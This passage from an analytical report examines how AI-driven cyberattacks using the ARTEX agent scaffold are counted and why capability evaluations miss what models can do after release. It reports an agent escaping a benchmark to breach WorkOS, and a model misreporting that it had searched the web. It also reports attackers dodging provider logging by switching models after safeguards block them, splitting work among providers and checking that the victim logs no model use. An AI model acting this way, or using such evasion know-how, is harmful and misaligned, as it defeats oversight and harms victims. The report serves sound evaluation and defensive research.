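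Many ARTEX consoles belong to researchers or to teams that test their own organisation's security, so an installation does not necessarily indicate an attack. But even a well-meaning researcher's console can do harm. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a benchmark test and broke into an internal application at WorkOS, which provides tools for software developers. WorkOS has since begun running ARTEX against its own systems.

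Censys found other software that it classes as a threat on 155 of its 1,465 hosts (10.6%). Its list of threats includes ScopeSentry, an ordinary scanning tool by ARTEX's developer, and Cobalt Strike, which professional testers also use, so this figure is not the share of hosts run by criminals. The number of consoles also doesn't limit the number of attacks, because one console can work through hundreds of targets.

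### Estimating how many consoles both scans missed

Two incomplete scans can provide an estimate of the total through *capture-recapture*, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose that the first scan finds n₁ hosts, the second finds n₂, and m hosts are in both. The second scan has then found a share m/n₁ of the first scan's hosts. If it found the same share of all N hosts, then n₂/N = m/n₁, and N = n₁n₂/m. A small correction reduces the error when the overlap is small:

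N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Take Check Point's 1,608 live hosts and Censys's 1,465, with two invented overlaps:

| Hosts in both scans (invented) | Hosts found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,073 | 2,355 | 282 |
| 500 | 2,573 | 4,707 | 2,134 |

A smaller overlap means each scan missed more of what the other found, so both probably missed more of the rest. The standard 95% margins of error are about 50 hosts either way in the first case and 280 in the second. These margins account only for chance, and the method's assumptions can cause much larger errors.

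One assumption is that the scans are independent, so that a host found by the first scan is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Scans for ARTEX probably violate this, because a host that one scan finds easily is usually easy for other scans to find too. Suppose 4,000 public consoles exist. Half use the standard port (the numbered entry point where a scanner looks first), and each scan finds 70% of those. The other half use unusual ports, and each scan finds 10% of those. Each scan then finds 1,600 hosts, with 1,000 in both. The formula gives 2,560 instead of 4,000, because the second scan mostly finds the same easy hosts.

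Researchers can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each kind of host. Suppose Check Point and Censys had 1,000 hosts in common, including all 650 in the two identical blocks. Outside the blocks, the scans would have found 958 and 815 hosts, with 350 in common, which gives an estimated total of 2,228. Adding the 650 gives 2,878, about 500 more than the 2,355 estimated from the combined data. This corrects only for differences that the researchers know about.

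The method also assumes that no hosts appear or disappear between the scans, which is false for ARTEX. Suppose that 2,000 consoles are online at any time, that each scan independently finds 70% of them, and that new consoles replace 30% of the old ones between the scans. The overlap falls from 980 to 686, and the estimate rises from about 2,000 to about 2,860, which is more than the 2,600 consoles that were online during at least one scan. Turnover inflates the estimate while shared blind spots reduce it, so an analyst who doesn't know the size of either effect can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

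At best, the formula estimates the number of consoles that a scan had some chance of finding. If another 3,000 sit behind firewalls that neither scan could get through, n₁, n₂ and m stay the same, and so does the estimate.

### What model providers can see

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can read logs of what users asked for and how the model responded. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes these logs as the clearest and most detailed source of information about such attacks. Anthropic used its logs to uncover the GTG-1002 spying campaign and count its targets. But a company's logs cover only its own users, and the public learns only what the company chooses to publish.

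If an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own machine, no provider has a log of it. According to the essay, attackers are likely to move away from hosted models if open-weight ones become comparably cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Many ARTEX operators already prefer Chinese models. If they pay DeepSeek for access, DeepSeek has a record, but outsiders can't use it unless the company releases it.

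Attackers can also divide their work among providers. According to Check Point, the person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies ran two commercial AI systems in parallel. One carried out the exploitation, and the other processed the stolen data and sent instructions back. If the systems came from different companies, each company would have seen only part of the operation.

Even a complete log may not show who made a request. Check Point notes that stolen access keys make an attacker's requests look like those of a legitimate customer. Censys found that 43 of the ARTEX hosts ran gateway or reseller software for AI models, which can combine many people's requests under one account. A provider that bans such an account may cut off dozens of users, or none if they have other keys.

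A falling number of abusive accounts does not prove that attacks are declining. When the safeguards of Claude Opus 5.5 intervened against one ARTEX operator, he continued with other models. In Anthropic's log, his attack would appear to end with the blocked requests. If stricter safeguards drive many attackers to other models, providers will report less abuse even though the number of attacks stays the same.

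### What decoys record

A honeypot is a system that looks worth attacking but has no real users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is an attacker or an automated scanner. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs tens of thousands of honeypots in a network called MadPot, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports figures from the network that AWS published on 3 December 2026. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third.

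These were attacks on AI systems, and ordinary programs may have carried out most of them. A count of attempts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one program can make a million attempts and the count can rise when the owner adds decoys.

Telling whether an intruder is an AI agent takes closer study. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes a decoy that offered tools for obtaining login details and running commands. The visitor correctly used one of them to steal fake login details within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and tried five ways of getting data out. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent, reasoning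 that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and that a fixed script could not have used them at all. A slower agent, or one with a person approving each step, would be harder to recognise.

Decoy login details can reveal what thieves do with the credentials they steal. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that six rented machines stole 53 fake AWS credentials from a group of honeypots in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the credentials to run an AI model. The record of these thefts is precise, but one person may control all six machines.

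Amazon learned the most from the working memory of ARTEX agents, which came with the requests they sent to MadPot decoys that imitated AI services. The memory named hundreds of other targets, though the agents had not necessarily breached them all. A few decoys therefore revealed far more activity than took place on them.

The same records show why honeypots miss some attacks. Cybernews reports that operators told agents to leave out mainland Chinese targets and government domains, so a decoy that looked like either would have recorded nothing from agents that obeyed. In one campaign, operators told the agents to prioritize companies' production sites over personal projects, so a decoy that looked like a hobbyist's server would have had few visits. Honeypots are least likely to catch an attacker who has chosen one company and has no reason to touch anything else.

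### Traces on victims' systems

Forensic investigators count only the intrusions that somebody noticed and asked them to examine. They usually have to infer that an AI was involved, because ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on the victim's machine. Sysdig, a cloud security company, inferred that AI was used in an intrusion on 28 November 2025, in which the attacker gained administrator rights in about eight minutes. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) lists the clues, including invented account numbers such as 123456789012 and a reference to a code repository that did not exist. More accurate models will make fewer such mistakes, so investigators can't rely on these clues for long.

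The attacker in that case also checked that the victim was not logging model use before calling nine AI models through the victim's account. The victim would have had no record of what the models wrote.

Investigators may know how many organisations an attacker targeted without knowing how many attacks succeeded. Help Net Security reports that Vapor Panda, a China-linked group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or less than 5%, but the others may have had no investigator or too few records. The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 targets. The two reports may define a breach differently, or one may be wrong.

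The intrusions that nobody investigates are harder to count. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If that rate applied to AI-driven attacks, each reported case would represent six or seven attacks. The rate may not apply, because it covers cybercrime in general and victims can't report intrusions they never discover. An intruder who quietly copies some files and leaves may never be counted. WorkOS acknowledged that it was slow to detect the researcher's agent, which had no reason to hide.

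### Late reports

Even after someone discovers an attack, it can take weeks to become public. The South Korean bank attacker's files had been open to anyone since mid-August 2026, so outsiders could have discovered the attacker about seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report. CrowdStrike took less time than that to report the bank intrusions, because they ran only from late September to early October, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

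Other delays varied widely. Sysdig published its findings 67 days after the intrusion, while Amazon reported the ARTEX records eight days after the last capture. In September, Amazon also identified a campaign against universities in East Asia in which agents used Cairn, another open-source scaffold. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) describes an agent finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in medical imaging software in about 11 minutes. Amazon published the case on 20 November, seven to eleven weeks after identifying it. Part of that delay may have been deliberate, since Amazon had reported the flaw to the software's developers, who issued their own warning two days before Amazon published.

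Such delays make recent months look quiet. Suppose that attacks double every month, and that investigators report 20% of them by the end of the same month, 60% by the end of the next, 80% a month later and all of them a month after that. These figures are invented. An observer who counts the reports at the end of October sees this:

| Month of attack | Actual attacks | Reported by the end of October |
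|---|---|---|
| July | 100 | 100 |
| August | 200 | 160 |
| September | 400 | 240 |
| October | 800 | 160 |

Attacks appear to have fallen by a third in October, although the true number doubled. The observer can correct for this by dividing each month's count by the share of attacks that investigators normally report in the time available. If that share is 20% for October, 160 reports imply 160 ÷ 0.2 = 800 attacks. But the correction works only if the reporting delay stays the same. If investigators now report 40% in the same time, 160 reports imply only 400 attacks.

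The delay probably did change for ARTEX, because other security companies knew what to look for after CrowdStrike's report. Several published cases of their own within weeks, and Microsoft traced some use back to August. Counting by publication date would place most of this activity in October and November. Late reports also affect the best field result, F(t). A success from August that becomes public in December raises the value for August, so any gap calculated in October is provisional.

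## Methods for estimating what an evaluation missed

Outside results arrive late and usually leave out failures, so an evaluator who wants to know what an evaluation missed has to estimate it. The evaluator can re-test the released model with newer scaffolds, measure how long unsolved tasks stay unsolved, recreate a real intrusion, or extrapolate from rare successes. These methods are much easier if the evaluator started keeping the necessary records before the release.

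### Re-testing the released model

To re-test a model, an evaluator needs the exact version that was released, the original tasks and the result of every original attempt. Three, six and twelve months after release, the evaluator runs the tasks again with the best public scaffolds then available, at the same maximum cost per attempt. The rise in the success rate is an estimate of G at each date, if the public scaffolds are close to the best that anyone has.

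The evaluator should also rerun the original scaffold each time. If the original scaffold's score has changed too, the new scaffold doesn't fully explain the difference in results, and the developer may have changed the model on its servers. Testing a saved copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem.

Comparing the scaffolds task by task is more precise than comparing averages from different tasks. Suppose the evaluator runs both scaffolds once on each of 40 tasks. Both solve 14, only the new one solves 9, only the old one solves 2, and neither solves the other 15. The old scaffold solves 40% and the new one 57.5%, a gain of 17.5 points. If each scaffold had run on its own set of 40 tasks, the 95% margin of error on that gain would be about 22 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. On the same tasks, the margin is about 15 points, because neither scaffold could have been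 given an easier set.

An evaluator who tries ten scaffolds and reports the best score will overstate the gain, since that score is probably due in part to luck. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the best scaffold on half of the tasks and measure its gain on the other half. Similarly, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes improving prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks and testing on another, because using the same tasks for both can overestimate a model's ability.

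A gain in time horizon can also be expressed in months of progress:

lag = D × log₂(h_new ÷ h_old)

D is the time the best models' horizon takes to double, and h_old and h_new are the same model's horizons with the old and new scaffolds. If a new scaffold raises the horizon from 60 to 150 minutes and D is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the lag is 4.7 × log₂(2.5), or about 6.2 months. Users with the new scaffold would then get results that the evaluator, using the old one, would not see until it tested a model released about six months later.

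The estimated lag is sensitive to both the new horizon and the doubling time. If the new horizon is between 100 and 225 minutes, the lag could be anywhere from 3.5 to 9 months. With AISI's earlier doubling time of 8 months, the same gain would equal a lag of 10.6 months. The token limit also matters, because horizons double faster when the limit is higher.

The main danger is that solutions leak between tests, or that a developer tunes a scaffold on the tasks the evaluator plans to reuse. The score then rises without the agent getting better at hacking. Private tasks, a closed network and transcript checks reduce this risk.

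Project Zero and Palisade Research have made the basic comparison in cybersecurity, but neither repeated it on a fixed schedule, so their results do not show how fast the gap grows.

### Time to first solution

Another approach is to list the tasks that nobody had solved when the model came out and record when someone first solves each one with that model. Evaluators need to verify and date each solution, and to record the date when they stop tracking a task, for example because its answer leaks or the developer withdraws the model.

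Suppose 20 tasks are unsolved at release. Outsiders solve 2 in month 1 and 3 in month 3. In month 4, the evaluator has to stop following 5 others, and in month 6 outsiders solve 2 more. Seven of the 20 tasks, or 35%, now have solutions. But this figure counts the five lost tasks as unsolved through month 6, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed unsolved.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, counts each task for as long as someone was watching it. At each date with a solution, it calculates the share of the remaining tasks that stayed unsolved, and multiplies these shares together:

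S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of tasks still under observation just before the date, d is the number solved on that date, and S(t) is the estimated share still unsolved at time t.

| Month | Under observation (n) | Solved (d) | Share staying unsolved | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.60 |

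Outsiders would have solved an estimated 40% of the tasks by month 6. Because there are so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way.

The method assumes that outsiders would have been as likely to solve the lost tasks as the ones that remained. This fails if tasks tend to be retired because someone is close to solving them. A researcher might publish a partial solution and force the evaluator to retire the task. If outsiders would have solved all five lost tasks by month 6, the share solved would be 12 out of 20, or 60%. If they would have solved none, it would be 7 out of 20, or 35%. An evaluator who doesn't know why the tasks were lost should report the full range of 35% to 60%.

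Some of the tasks that outsiders solve don't require better methods, because the evaluator's own agent could have solved them with a few more attempts. To account for this, the evaluator can keep running the original agent on the same tasks and plot its results as a second curve. If outsiders and the original agent have made similar numbers of attempts, the difference between the curves is due to better methods rather than repetition.

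Months are also a poor measure of effort, because the curve flattens when people move on to a better model, even if another hundred attempts would have solved more tasks. A public competition could record the number of attempts or tokens behind each entry and use that to measure effort instead of months.

To get a success rate from a first solution, the evaluator has to run the winning setup on the task repeatedly. It is unclear whether anyone has used this method to evaluate hacking. Irregular's FrontierCyber would be a natural place to try it, since models have left many of its challenges unsolved. But the evaluator would have to stop tracking a challenge as soon as someone published a flaw that made it easier.

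### Rebuilding an intrusion

An evaluator can turn a past attack into a task rather than wait for outsiders to try its existing tasks. This requires the victim's network layout and software versions, the attacker's starting point, and preferably the attacker's own logs, scaffold and instructions. The evaluator builds a copy of the network as a cyber range and repeats the recorded attack by hand to confirm that it works there. Then the agent from the original evaluation tries to break in under the same token limit.

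If the original agent fails, the evaluator can change one condition at a time to find out why. The following results are invented and assume that the attacker used the model that the evaluator had tested:

| | Evaluator's token limit | Attacker's token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's scaffold | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Attacker's scaffold | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The attacker's full setup succeeds 70% of the time and the evaluator's 5%, a gap of 65 points on this network. Changing only the scaffold adds 40 points, and changing only the token limit adds 15. The other 10 appear only when both change, perhaps because the attacker's scaffold makes better use of a long run. The evaluator could measure the effect of human help the same way, by giving the agent the operator's recorded hints in some runs but not others.

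Investigators look most closely at the networks an attacker broke into, which can exaggerate the gap between the attacker's success rate and the evaluator's. Suppose the attacker in this example had tried 30 organisations and entered four. His setup succeeds 70% of the time on networks like those four and 2% of the time on networks like the other 26, so its average over all 30 is about 11%. If the evaluator's agent succeeds 5% of the time on networks like the four and never on the others, its average is less than 1%. The gap is 65 points on the four networks but only about 10 across all 30. An evaluator therefore needs to rebuild some of the networks the attacker failed to enter too, which is possible only if the attacker's records describe them.

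Details are hard to get even for successful attacks, because victims rarely want to publish a plan of their network. A European reporting rule could help. *AI Act Documents* reproduces the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must tell the EU's AI Office which model contributed to a serious incident and what chain of events led to it. They must also analyse the causes, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is normally due within five days after the company learns its model was involved. Confidentiality rules cover these reports, so an outside evaluator would still need cooperation from the AI Office or the company.

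Some parts of an attack can't be rebuilt, such as a cloud service that belongs to someone else. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried using a language model to imitate missing services. They replayed OpenAI employees' coding sessions and had one model invent the responses of the tools that another model was using. A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

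The result is encouraging, but the method is harder to apply to a hacking agent. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. An evaluator's agent may well do so, for example by attacking a different machine first. A simulator could also give a service a weakness that the real one never had.

Benchmarks such as CVE-Bench and CyberGym already use real flaws, so parts of this method are established in cybersecurity. It is less clear whether anyone has rebuilt a complete AI-driven intrusion and run an evaluator's original agent on it. The flaw in medical imaging software that an agent found and exploited in about 11 minutes could be a good first case, if the developers would provide the unpatched version. It involves one program rather than a whole company, and the agent was fast enough that repeated runs would take little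 time.

### Extrapolating from rare successes

Some successes can be too rare to appear in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how the most dangerous of many requests will perform when the evaluator has tried only a few hundred. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied requests for chemical and biological information and misaligned actions such as seeking power. They did not study hacking, so using the method in cyber evaluations is still a proposal.

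A request that fails once may still succeed if repeated. Jones and colleagues call its chance of success the *elicitation probability*. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and gives a harmful answer once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. A single trial would almost certainly end in refusal, but evaluators can use repeated trials to distinguish this request from one that never works.

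The next step is to see how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests a simple pattern for many distributions. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall in a straight line:

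ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of requests with a score above ψ, and a is negative. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, the straight line implies a power law:

−log₁₀ Q(n) = A × n^(−k)

A and k are constants that come from the fitted line. The next table shows an invented case, simplified to two measured points.

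| Requests (n) | Q(n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 4 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 2.25 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 1.69 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces the figure in the third column by a quarter. If the best of 1,000 requests in a test works about 0.1% of the time, the predicted rate for the best of 100,000 is therefore about 2%.

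Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests they had held back. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Over a wider set of test sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A tenfold error is large for an evaluator deciding whether an attack will work one time in 20 or one time in 200.

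To apply this method to hacking, an evaluator would replace each request with a setup (a particular prompt and scaffold) and estimate how often the model completes a task with it. Running 1,000 setups 100 times each on "The Last Ones", at $85 per run, would cost $8.5 million. If a setup succeeded 0.1% of the time, 100 runs would usually still include no successes. Jones and colleagues avoided most of this cost by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model, without sampling whole answers. No such shortcut exists for an attack in which each command depends on how a computer responded to the last one. Short capture-the-flag tasks are a more realistic place to start.

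The method also assumes that the test and later use draw on the same kinds of requests, and that attackers don't adapt. Both assumptions are doubtful for hacking. A sample of 100 ordinary designs may contain no sign of a rare trick that would greatly improve a scaffold, so a line fitted to the ten best would leave out that improvement. The forecast estimates only what more attempts of the same sort would achieve.

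### Checking forecasts against later use

Cyber evaluators could compare their forecasts with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did for chatbot misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about whether the model had used a tool. The researchers took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies was their forecast. After release, they measured the same share in users' conversations with the new model.

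They analysed a total of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and many rates hardly changed between models, so a forecast of no change would probably have had a high correlation too.

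The researchers made that comparison for GPT-5.4. Their forecast was better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories but not better overall. It did best where rates had changed most, beating that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

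Williams and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors by running GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations in the test environment. Any difference from the real rates had to come from the environment, because the model and the conversations were the same. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A cyber evaluator could make the same kind of check by running an outside team's exact agent on the evaluator's own servers. If the agent scores lower there than the team reported, part of the apparent gap comes from the environment.

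In the GPT-5.4 test, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, but the forecasts used an update to the method made after the model's release. A stricter test would give the complete method and its predictions to someone else beforehand. The approach also provides little information about very rare events. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

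An evaluator who measured 30% on a cyber range at release might predict, with 80% confidence, that the best outside result after six months will be between 35% and 60% at no more than $200 per attempt. If the evaluator makes such predictions for ten models, about eight should come true. The method is worth using only if its predictions are more accurate than two simple guesses, that there will be no gap between the release result and the later one, and that the gap will be the same as for the previous model.

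### How incomplete records bias the estimates

Outsiders choose what to publish, developers change their models, and few people report how often they tried. These problems affect the methods differently.

| Method | Selective publication | Model updates | Unknown attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-testing | Too low if the best scaffolds stay private | Too high or too low, unless the original scaffold runs again as a check | Small effect, since the evaluator counts the new runs |
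| Time to first solution | Too low if people keep solutions secret | Too high if a newer version gets credit under the old name | Persistence looks like better methods |
| Incident replay | Too high if only successful attacks become ranges | Too high or too low if the attacker's version is gone | A lucky break-in looks typical until the evaluator repeats it |
| Forecasting | Too low if the sample lacks attackers' best setups | The forecast may no longer apply | The evaluator doesn't know how far to extend the line |

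The last problem can be large. In the invented forecast above, the best of 10,000 requests works 0.56% of the time and the best of 100,000 works 2.1% of the time. An evaluator who misjudges the number of requests by a factor of ten here will misjudge the best one's success rate by a factor of almost four.

Comparing a re-test with a replay gives a rough check on both, because some of their biases run in opposite directions. Secret scaffolds make the re-test underestimate the gap, while selecting successful attacks makes the replay overestimate it. If a re-test finds a gap of 15 points and a replay finds 40, the true gap may lie between them. These figures are not strict bounds, because the two methods measure success on different tasks.

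### Safety margins and re-test dates

An estimate of the gap is useful mainly because a developer has to decide on safeguards before outsiders have used the model. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once its 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours, and re-tests of earlier models found that better scaffolds multiplied their horizons by 2.5 in the year after release. The developer should then apply the safeguards to any new model with a measured horizon above 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 hours, which leaves a safety margin of 4.8 hours.

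If 2.5 is an average, about half of all models may gain more than that. A more careful developer would use the largest gain on record. If that record covers six models and the next model's gain comes from the same distribution, there is a one-in-seven chance that it will exceed the largest of the six. That assumption may not hold, because newer models have gained more from large token budgets than older ones did.

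Re-testing more often allows a smaller margin. If the gain of 2.5 builds up steadily over the year, a model's horizon grows by a factor of 2.5^(1/4), or about 1.26, every three months. A developer who re-tests every quarter could set the limit at about 6.4 hours instead of 3.2. The same growth rate gives a latest date for the re-test. A model that measures 5 hours at release would reach 8 hours after

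12 × log₂(8 ÷ 5) ÷ log₂(2.5) ≈ 6.2 months

The developer would have to test the model well before then, to leave time to run the test and strengthen the safeguards. Scaffolds also tend to improve in jumps, so testing on a fixed schedule isn't enough by itself.

Testing more often justifies a smaller safety margin only if the developer can still act on a bad result, which isn't the case for open-weight models. The margin for an open-weight model has to cover everything people may get it to do for as long as they use it. Re-testing the model can still help to warn defenders and to set a better margin for the next release.

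### Existing triggers and European rules

In *Early lessons*, AISI lists events after which a "more sophisticated approach" would test a model again. One is the model overtaking the previous best on general tests. Others are significant changes to the system after release, such as web search, a longer memory for text or a service that lets users retrain the model. Outside developments also count, such as a new agent framework or a new way of getting past safeguards. The publication of ARTEX in July 2026 would have qualified, and retesting then might have shown which models became more dangerous with it. AISI presented this as a better way of working but did not commit to it.

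A re-test need not repeat the whole evaluation. AISI described a light, automated round that takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of work by specialists and then, if necessary, several weeks of more intensive testing. AISI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how often the light round would miss something the longer stages would find. This matters particularly for re-testing, because an automated round with the old scaffold would miss the improvements that the re-test is meant to detect.

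Industry practice focuses on the period before release. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI developers, lists three points when developers often run cyber evaluations: before they add safeguards, after they add them, and as close to release as possible. The report recommends continuous monitoring of how well the safeguards work after release. It also notes that developers elicit abilities in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. A margin one company calculates from its own re-tests may therefore be wrong for another company with a weaker scaffold.

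The EU code's written requirements go further. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, user access or the computing power available to users, among other things. They must also monitor the model after release, for example through public leaderboards, rewards for reported flaws, or searches of software repositories and forums. METR (2025) includes trigger points and safety margins in an example framework based partly on the code. The code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a company claims that a new model is as safe as an earlier one, but it doesn't give a number.

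The code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and it gives 20 business days only as an example. A company could justify a shorter period, though a difficult cyber evaluation could need more time.

The elicitation requirement is more demanding. Evaluators must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must use scaffolds and tools like those they expect its users to have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with the published practice of eight developers and records measures such as flexible token limits in cyber evaluations.

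Twenty days may not be enough to meet that standard. The code's definition of outside threats to an organisation describes a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code doesn't apply this definition to elicitation, but it gives an idea of the resources a serious attacker might have. Ten people would put in about 600 working days over three months, compared with 100 for five evaluators over 20 days. The evaluators may make up some of the difference with better access to the model, and a margin has to cover the rest.
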